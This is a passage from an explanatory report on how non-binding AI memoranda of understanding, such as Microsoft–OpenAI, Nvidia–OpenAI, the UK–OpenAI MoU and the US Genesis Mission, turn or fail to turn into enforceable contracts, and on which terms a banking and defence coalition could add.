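Reputation should give the coalition's members a stronger reason to keep their commitments than it gave Hwang's buyers and sellers, because British banks and defence firms will deal with each other and the government repeatedly. The lawyers in Hwang's study said that reputation matters in close-knit circles such as technology acquisitions, where a seller can learn about a buyer with one phone call. But breaking a commitment can hurt a member's reputation only if the commitment is clear.

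Nearly all of the organisational benefit remains. A head of AI with a signed memorandum can ask for two investigators for three months, and an engineer at Cosine knows whom to ring about money-laundering alerts. Hwang's theory therefore suggests that the coalition will produce meetings and lists of tasks, but it gives little reason to expect purchases.

### What followed five other documents

Microsoft and OpenAI followed through fastest. On 11 September 2025, they announced that they had signed a non-binding MoU on the next phase of their partnership and were working on a definitive agreement (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2025). They signed that agreement 47 days later.

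OpenAI (2025) described its contract with Microsoft on 28 October. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and held about 27 per cent of it, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, because some of their rights depended on it.

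This fits Hwang's account well. The two companies had been partners since 2019 and had presumably settled most of the difficult points before they announced anything. But the September statement contained no terms, so outsiders can't confirm the other half of her finding, that the contract stays close to the MoU.

On 22 September, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's chips. The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

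Ten weeks later, in early December, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors there was still no definitive agreement with OpenAI. At the end of January, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment". According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately.

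On 27 February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $30 billion from Nvidia as part of a larger funding round. OpenAI also said it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's new systems, 3 for running models and 2 for training them. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, had reported that the $30 billion would replace the plan in the letter.

Nvidia did follow through, but with less than a third of the maximum sum. Hwang's lawyers would have expected two companies that knew each other well to reach a deal, but not with a cut this large. The letter included an amount and a quantity, like a merger term sheet, but the amount was a ceiling and the details were open. If the Journal's report is right, people at Nvidia still had doubts that merger parties would normally have resolved before signing. A letter can therefore include a price that its signatories haven't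 agreed on.

The British government's memorandum with OpenAI has produced less. In March 2026, more than seven months after the signing, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* reported that DSIT, in response to a freedom of information request, said it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI". UKTN quotes no explanation or defence from the department.

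The request came from Valliance, a consultancy that calls itself "AI-native". Its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, said Britain has plenty of ambition and spending but struggles to deliver. Valliance has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to adopt AI faster, but DSIT's answer is clear regardless of who asked.

The answer also covers only one department and one kind of activity, trials, which DSIT never promised to run. It doesn't cover research with the AI Security Institute or the work of other ministries. The Ministry of Justice, for example, announced in October 2025 that about 2,500 of its staff would get ChatGPT. It is debatable whether that counts as a result of the MoU, since a ministry can buy software without one. Still, ministers had presented the partnership as a way to improve public services, and in seven months it had not led the department that signed it to test anything.

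The US and British governments signed their technology MoU at Chequers on 18 September 2025, intending to run joint research programmes in AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and to bring their two AI testing institutes closer together. The text, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spending money. Ministers intended to set up a working group under the MoU within six months.

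But the six months begin only when the MoU takes effect, which is to happen "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal. Neither government has to define substantive progress. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the US had suspended the technology deal because it was dissatisfied with the trade talks. The MoU provides for 180 days' notice of withdrawal if the governments can't agree on a date, but either can delay without notice. It is unclear whether the working group has ever met. Scientists who had planned joint projects could do little about a trade dispute, which suggests that an MoU is less reliable when it depends on a larger deal negotiated by other people.

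The Global Telco AI Alliance resembles Lumen Sovereign most closely, because its members wanted a model made for their own industry. Deutsche Telekom, the Emirati company e&, Singtel of Singapore and South Korea's SK Telecom signed an MoU in July 2023. Japan's SoftBank joined them, and in February 2024 the five announced plans for a joint company to develop language models for telecoms work, such as answering customers in several languages. They signed a joint venture agreement that June.

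Within a year, an MoU between potential users of a model had become a contract to form a joint venture. The five operate mostly in different countries, so they had less to fear from sharing their plans than Lloyds and NatWest do. They were also prepared to own the developer rather than advise it. But it is unclear whether the joint venture ever trained a working model.

### Why nobody knows the success rate

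The five cases can support quite different conclusions, depending on what counts as success.

| Document | Did a contract or money follow? | Did the signatories get what they had announced? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI MoU | Yes, after 47 days | They got the definitive agreement; they had announced no terms |
| Nvidia–OpenAI letter of intent | Yes, after five months | Partly: $30 billion instead of up to $100 billion |
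| UK–OpenAI MoU | Debatable: the Ministry of Justice took up ChatGPT | Little, though they had promised little |
| US–UK technology MoU | None known | No, Washington reportedly suspended it |
| Global Telco AI Alliance MoU | Yes, a joint venture agreement within a year | Unclear, since the model may not exist |

Three of the five succeeded if success means contracts and money, or four if the Ministry of Justice is counted. Microsoft and OpenAI had announced almost nothing, and they were the only signatories that clearly got everything they had announced.

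Five documents are also far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if these were a random sample of all AI memoranda, three successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

The well-known memoranda are not a random sample, because they are known for their famous signatories or enormous sums, and most memoranda involve neither. News coverage also makes success look more common than it is. Suppose that organisations sign 1,000 memoranda and 100 lead to contracts. If the signatories announce all 100 contracts but journalists follow up only 20 of the 900 failures, anyone who collects cases from the news will find 120 and calculate a success rate of 83 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Freedom of information requests can bias the count the other way, because people often make them when they suspect that nothing has happened.

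To measure the rate of follow-through properly, a researcher would have to list every AI memorandum that organisations signed in a given year, including the obscure ones, decide in advance what counts as follow-through, and then give signatories time to act. Lumen Sovereign's first signatories joined only six months ago, so it would be premature to count it as a failure today, just as it would have been to write off the Nvidia letter in December 2025. Many memoranda remain unpublished, so the list would still be incomplete.

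*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured follow-through on public pledges. It scored all 16 companies that had accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden administration, starting in 2023, by checking what they had made public against a detailed marking scheme for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

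The researchers included every signatory, so their average describes the whole group, which no collection of well-known MoUs can do. The average doesn't transfer directly to memoranda, because a pledge lacks the counterparty that a memorandum has. It also measures only what companies disclosed, so a developer that guards its parameters well but keeps the details secret would have scored zero. An outsider trying to find out whether HSBC or Thales has kept its promises to Cosine would also have to rely on what the companies disclose.

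## What turns a memorandum into enforceable commitments?

The signatories of an MoU usually become bound by signing a further contract that defines a result, sets a price and a date, and settles who decides whether the result is good enough. The US Genesis Mission is a well-documented example, because the Department of Energy has published both the names of its MoU signatories and the model contracts it offered later. The department took a little over six months to get from the memoranda to the contracts.

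### From 24 memoranda to a contract

According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the 24 organisations that signed MoUs in December 2025 had either answered a public request for information or already had related projects with the department and its national laboratories. They hadn't won a competition to take part. The department announced one technical condition, that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they mustn't depend on one company's chips or model design.

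The U.S. Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes four working groups on building and checking AI models, combining data under common standards, supercomputers and cloud services, and robotics. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* adds that the groups would work on model reliability and data governance standards, which is similar to what Lumen Sovereign's members have agreed to do.

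The consortium's working groups can propose a standard but don't appear to be able to impose one. RTI International, the research institute that administers the consortium, describes them as a way for members to form teams and develop ideas "under future project agreements". Members who agree in a working group on how to document their data still have to write this into a contract before anyone can enforce it.

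The department awarded its own money through a separate competition among teams. It published the contracts for the winners on 2 July as *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), and announced the first selected projects on 22 July. A company that had signed an MoU in December still had to apply, or join a team that did.

### What the $800 million includes

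Along with those first projects, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from consortium members. The consortium then had 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations, not counting the government's own laboratories and sites, so the average was about $20 million each. The total includes computing time and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The department gave no breakdown, so direct funding could be most of the total or almost none of it.

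Credits are hard to value. Suppose a cloud company promises 10 million GPU-hours and values them at its list price of $4 an hour, or $40 million. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle and cost $1 an hour to run, the gift costs the company $10 million. The gift's value to the department depends on how many of those hours scientists use.

The department calls the support "committed", but its phrase "reported commitments by consortium members" suggests that it added up figures the members had supplied. It doesn't say whether they signed contracts to deliver. American courts generally won't enforce a promise of a gift unless the recipient gives something in return or has reasonably relied on the promise. A member that reported a figure could therefore probably change its mind, unless it had signed a supply agreement.

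The funding contracts can make such a contribution binding. A team may have to cover part of a project's cost, in cash or in kind, and must be able to prove when it applies that it has the resources. The contract then lists the team's share for each milestone. A company that had only offered GPU-hours to the consortium could therefore owe them under a project contract.

By October the reported sums had grown. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are donating $2.4 billion to the mission. It is unclear whether this includes any of the $800 million from July.

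### Anthropic's absence from the partner list

On 8 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy listed 66 partner organisations on its Genesis Mission page. Of the 24 that had signed in December, only Anthropic was missing.

The department gave no reason on the page, and the cause remains unknown. The export order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 can't have been the cause, because the company received it four days later. Anthropic was among the donors in October, so if it had stopped taking part, it had resumed by then.

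An ordinary MoU gives a signatory no right to stay on a list of partners, and neither side has to explain a change. Under the department's model contract, a party must give written notice to leave.

### Milestones and payment

The model contract is an "other transaction" agreement, a form that US agencies use to fund research outside the ordinary rules for purchases, grants and loans. The department offers one version in which it pays for completed milestones and another in which it reimburses costs. In the milestone version, the "awardee" leads the team that does the work. In a comparison with Lumen Sovereign, a bank would take the department's place and Cosine would take the awardee's.

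Under the contract's four milestones, the team signs agreements among its own members, then prepares the data, builds the model and closes the project. The department left a blank in the model milestone for "specific details on the performance characteristics of a successful model". Optional wording after the blank covers interpretability (how well people can understand why a model gives its answers), control and resistance to attack.

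Whoever fills in that blank strongly influences the design. A bank could insert its targets for money-laundering alerts and the rule that no data leaves its network. But it would have to know what it wanted before signing, because later changes to the milestones need both parties' signatures. A bank with only an MoU can make new requests at any time, but Cosine can refuse any of them.

The order of the milestones also matters. The department pays for and authorises each new milestone only after approving the one before, so it can reject the data before the team trains a model on it. A bank with the same right could stop Cosine from using unsuitable data while the mistake was still cheap to correct. (The template requires the team to build the model from data prepared in "Milestone 3", which is the model milestone itself. The department evidently meant Milestone 2. Even a binding requirement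 is only as good as its drafting.)

The department pays after it has accepted the work, received the reports and checked that the team met the criteria. It must pay within 30 days of the team's request. Suppose a bank agreed to pay £300,000 for the data and £700,000 for the model. If the model refused too many harmless questions about money laundering, the bank could withhold the £700,000 until Cosine fixed the problem, whereas under an MoU it could only threaten not to buy.

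Payment on acceptance would give a developer with 30 employees a strong reason to follow the specification, but the developer would have to pay salaries and other costs until the bank accepted the work. The bank could solve this problem by reimbursing costs along the way, though it would bear more of the loss if the model failed.

### The ten-day decision

The department has ten business days to accept or reject a deliverable in writing. It may not withhold acceptance unreasonably, and if it rejects a deliverable, it must describe the specific fault and give the team a chance to repair it. The deadline protects the developer less than it seems to, because the team gets neither automatic acceptance nor compensation if the department misses it.

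A bank with these rights could reject a model that missed 10 of 200 suspicious alerts when the contract allowed four misses, but not because a rival had since released a cheaper model. A complaint that the model was "not secure enough" would be unlikely to succeed if the contract contained no security test.

Ten days is enough for software to score a model on 4,000 old alerts, but a trial alongside investigators takes a few months. A bank might therefore pay 70 per cent after the first test and the rest after a three-month trial. The bank would keep some influence during the trial, and the developer would get most of its money earlier.

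### The review at six months

After six months, the department reviews each project and decides whether to continue it. The team first submits a report that compares its results, spending and schedule with the plan, and explains any changes to the approach or the team.

Cosine's members have no known deadline of this kind. With a review, a bank could demand an answer to a problem it raised in the second month, and stop paying if it didn't get one. It would also have to tell its own managers whether the project was still worth the staff time.

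The review date would need more thought for a model like Lumen Sovereign. Six months from the announcement of Cosine's coalition is 8 December 2026, but Cosine had planned its main scale-up for the third quarter. A review in December would come too late to affect the architecture or most of the training data. Members would gain much more from a review held after Cosine had tested small versions and before it started the large run.

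### Data and patents

The team members have 30 days from the start of the contract to sign an agreement among themselves on who gets which rights to the data, the code, the tests and the model, including its weights (parameters). The department won't accept the first milestone without proof that they have signed.

Rights over the weights can affect who is able to change a model long after delivery. A member that owns the weights, or has a permanent licence to change them, can hire another developer to retrain the model, while a member that only has permission to run it must persuade the original developer to make any change. Cosine's members would benefit from agreeing on these rights before they lend their best investigators to the project.

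The department offers standard and simplified terms on patents, and "open" and "proprietary" terms on data. The standard patent terms are numbered after a federal clause, 401.14, that normally lets the inventing organisation keep the patent and gives the government a free licence to use the invention. The awardee must report its inventions before it gets paid. It may mark most of the data it delivers as protected, but not a summary report or general test results. The department could therefore publish how well a model performs even if the other data stays secret.

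The awardee must also certify that it has reviewed every dataset, software library and pre-trained model it used, and that to its knowledge it has the rights it needs. It must keep the sourcing and licensing records for inspection. If Cosine signed the same certificate, it would have to be ready to show members which model, if any, Lumen Sovereign started from. The certificate wouldn't prove that the base model's original developer had the right to use all its data, because Cosine could vouch only for what it knew.

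The security rules in the model contract exclude foreign organisations unless the department grants a waiver, and require the team to work in the United States, but they don't specify where a pre-trained model has to come from. A British consortium that wanted to guarantee a domestic origin would need a separate clause.

### Leaving, and settling disputes

Even the binding contract doesn't oblige the two sides to finish the model, because either can leave on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. The department can also end the contract if the team misses a milestone, seriously breaks the terms or becomes insolvent. It has to pay only as long as Congress has provided the money.

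If the department ends the contract without a reason, the team can ask for payment for the part of the current milestone it has completed. A department official decides whether to pay and how much. If the milestone is worth $2 million and the team is halfway through, it might receive $1 million, or nothing. The department's liability for ending the contract can't exceed the $2 million, and the team can't claim lost profits.

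The lawyers in Hwang's *Deal Momentum* said that merger parties almost never abandoned their non-binding documents. The Genesis contract is binding, yet either side can abandon it within a month. A bank with the same terms could not rely on the developer to complete the project, but it would not have to pay for a model it hadn't received.

The department also has an advantage in disputes. The two sides first try to agree, with outside help if necessary. If they can't, a department official decides, and the awardee can appeal only to a more senior official in the same department. Cosine would be very unlikely to let HSBC judge HSBC's own complaints, so a private consortium would need an independent expert.

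An additional clause would have spared RTS and Müller some of their trouble over the dairy equipment. The Genesis contract, for example, is valid only once both sides have signed it, and the department's technical staff can't change the work, price or schedule by giving advice. English law allows similar restrictions. In a 2018 dispute over office fees, the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause that required the parties to put changes in writing and sign them. With such terms, a bank's engineers could discuss ideas with Cosine without accidentally committing the bank to buy anything.

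### Other binding forms

The Genesis contract suits one customer and one team. When a dozen organisations want to influence the same model, they may prefer an arrangement that also governs how they make decisions together.

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium used a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract between a federal laboratory and outside partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Under such an agreement, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and rights to inventions, but it can't pay its partners. The members worked with NIST on guidelines and tests for AI in general rather than for any particular model.

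The agreement gave members little control over the agenda. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent them a revised version that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills sought from members and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. A member that disagreed could leave. A research agreement can protect a company's secrets and inventions without giving it any say in the standards.

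A membership agreement is better for making joint decisions. Members pay an annual fee to an association, accept its rules and get a vote. FINOS, which wrote the AI framework for financial firms, works roughly like this, and its highest-paying members get seats on the board. If Cosine's members formed an association, it could sign one contract with Cosine on behalf of all of them and enforce one set of standards. The members would have to agree on those standards first, and competition lawyers would want to review any joint purchasing negotiations between rival banks.

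A joint company goes further because its members own the developer. The telecoms companies in the Global Telco AI Alliance chose this form. Under English company law, ordinary decisions need more than half the votes, and major ones, such as changing the company's constitution, need at least three quarters. If Lumen's twelve signatories held equal shares, the four defence firms could together block a major change, but the three telecoms firms couldn't, because the other nine members would have exactly 75 per cent.

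Owning shares still wouldn't let a bank dictate a use case, because directors must act in the company's interests even if a shareholder appointed them. The members would also have to pay the developer's bills, and could lose their investment if the model failed.

The European Future AI Lab may eventually combine public and private control. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, including €800 million over five years from private founders such as AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. The countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. Each year's share would be 200 times Cosine's whole award. At the €2 per GPU-hour assumed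 for EngGPT2, the five years of computing time would be worth about €1 billion.

Much of this is still only planned. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the countries have not yet set their exact contributions. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* expects operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The founders also need approval for a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity through which at least three EU countries can run a shared project. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* reports that eight countries have already used this form for education.

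Member states must hold most of the votes in an EDIC, even when private partners contribute more money. If the EDIC decides what the laboratory researches, AMD and Schwarz Digits could therefore help pay €800 million and still be outvoted on every research decision. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that the laboratory's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

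Setting up such an institution takes time. In *Frontier AI initiative*, CFG, a European think tank, expected a "European Frontier AI Initiative" to launch in the first quarter of 2026. This appears to be the same project under an earlier name. If so, it started at least eight months late. The organisers used the time to discuss the research. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* also mentions robots and other "physical AI", as well as "world models", which predict how an environment will change. As with Lumen Sovereign, part of the agenda is already set for partners who join now.

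CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends a more formal alternative, a Joint Undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's main treaty, which the EU would create by law with member countries and companies. CFG estimated that its proposed laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in the first three years, about 30 times the funding that the European Future AI Lab has announced.

| Form | Who pays | Who decides | Who owns the result | How a member leaves |
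|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis milestone contract | The department, after acceptance; the team may share the cost | The department accepts or rejects; the team does the work | Team members, as they agree, with some rights for the government | Either side gives 30 days' notice |
| Research agreement, as at the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Each member covers its own costs | NIST | Usually the inventor, with a free licence for the government | Normally by written notice |
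| Membership agreement | Members, through annual fees | Members or their elected board | The association, which may publish it | Usually at the end of a paid year, without a refund |
| Joint company | Shareholders | Directors and shareholders | The company | By selling its shares, often to the other members first |
| European Future AI Lab | Private founders, with computing from the countries | Mostly the countries, if the planned EDIC controls it | For its founding rules to settle, though it plans open science | For its founding rules to settle |

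### What Lumen's members would have to add

Even if Lumen Sovereign's standards were enforceable, a judge would probably not order Cosine to train a different model, because English courts rarely force a company to carry on complicated work. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket in Sheffield stay open, although its lease required it to, and left the landlord with a claim for damages. A claim for damages against Cosine, which has a reported $15 million in funding, might not be worth much. Members would do better with terms that let them withhold money or delay the release themselves.

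| Term to add | What it would let members do | Cost in speed | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards with tests and pass marks | Point to a definite promise that Cosine has broken | Weeks of drafting before training | Later changes need Cosine's agreement |
| Approval of the data and base model | Stop an unsuitable choice before the main run | Training waits for the decision | Cosine can't replace data freely |
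| Payment on acceptance | Withhold money from a model that fails | Cosine may have to raise money first | Members must pay for a model that passes, even if a better one exists |
| Test before release | Delay the launch until Cosine repairs a fault | Each failure postpones the launch | Cosine no longer chooses the date alone |
| Records and inspection | Check which data and models Cosine used | Engineers spend time on paperwork | Cosine has to show trade secrets to an inspector |
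| Voting rule | Settle conflicts between members' requests | A ballot for each important change | Outvoted members have to accept the result |
| Independent expert | Get a ruling without going to court | Days or weeks for each dispute | Both sides give up the last word |
| Exit terms | Recover their data, and get the source code if Cosine fails | Little | Members who leave early may lose what they have paid |

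Drafting alone could take up much of the design phase. Suppose the twelve members need three rounds of comments, and each member takes ten working days per round. If they all review the draft at the same time, this takes six weeks, about a fifth of the period between the June announcement and the end of the year. If they review it one after another, it takes 360 working days, and Cosine would have launched the model long before they finished.

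Payment on acceptance may cost members less than they expect. In the earlier example, a bank spent £150,000 in staff time on joining for a chance of a £3 million benefit, and a £200,000 fee in advance raised the lowest worthwhile chance of success from 5 to 12 per cent. If the bank owes the fee only when the model passes, the lowest worthwhile chance is just 5.4 per cent. Twelve such promises would be worth £2.4 million to Cosine if it succeeded. They might also help Cosine borrow the money it needed in the meantime, because they are evidence of demand.

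The right to stop a release needs a careful voting rule. Suppose each of twelve members has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that matters to it, independently of the others. If any one of them can block the launch, the chance of a delay is 72 per cent. If at least four must object, the chance is less than 3 per cent. Serious faults would worry several members, so a threshold of three or four would probably catch most of them. But it would not protect a member with an unusual need, such as a defence firm that finds a leak only its own network would reveal. That member should have the right to refuse delivery and keep its money, without delaying the release for everyone else.

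The members may not all need to sign a contract. Two or three likely buyers could negotiate a short one with Cosine that covers a few standards, a test and a payment, while the rest continue to give advice under the MoU. This would be much quicker, and Cosine would know which members were paying for their requests. The other members would benefit from the records and tests without paying for them, but they would get a model built mainly to the buyers' standards. If a bank and a defence firm each signed, Cosine would have to check that it hadn't promised one of them detailed central logs and the other none.

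It is probably too late for the first version of Lumen Sovereign to include most terms that affect training. Members could still agree on inspection, acceptance tests and payment before the planned launch in early 2027. A right to approve the base model or the training data would have to wait for the next version.
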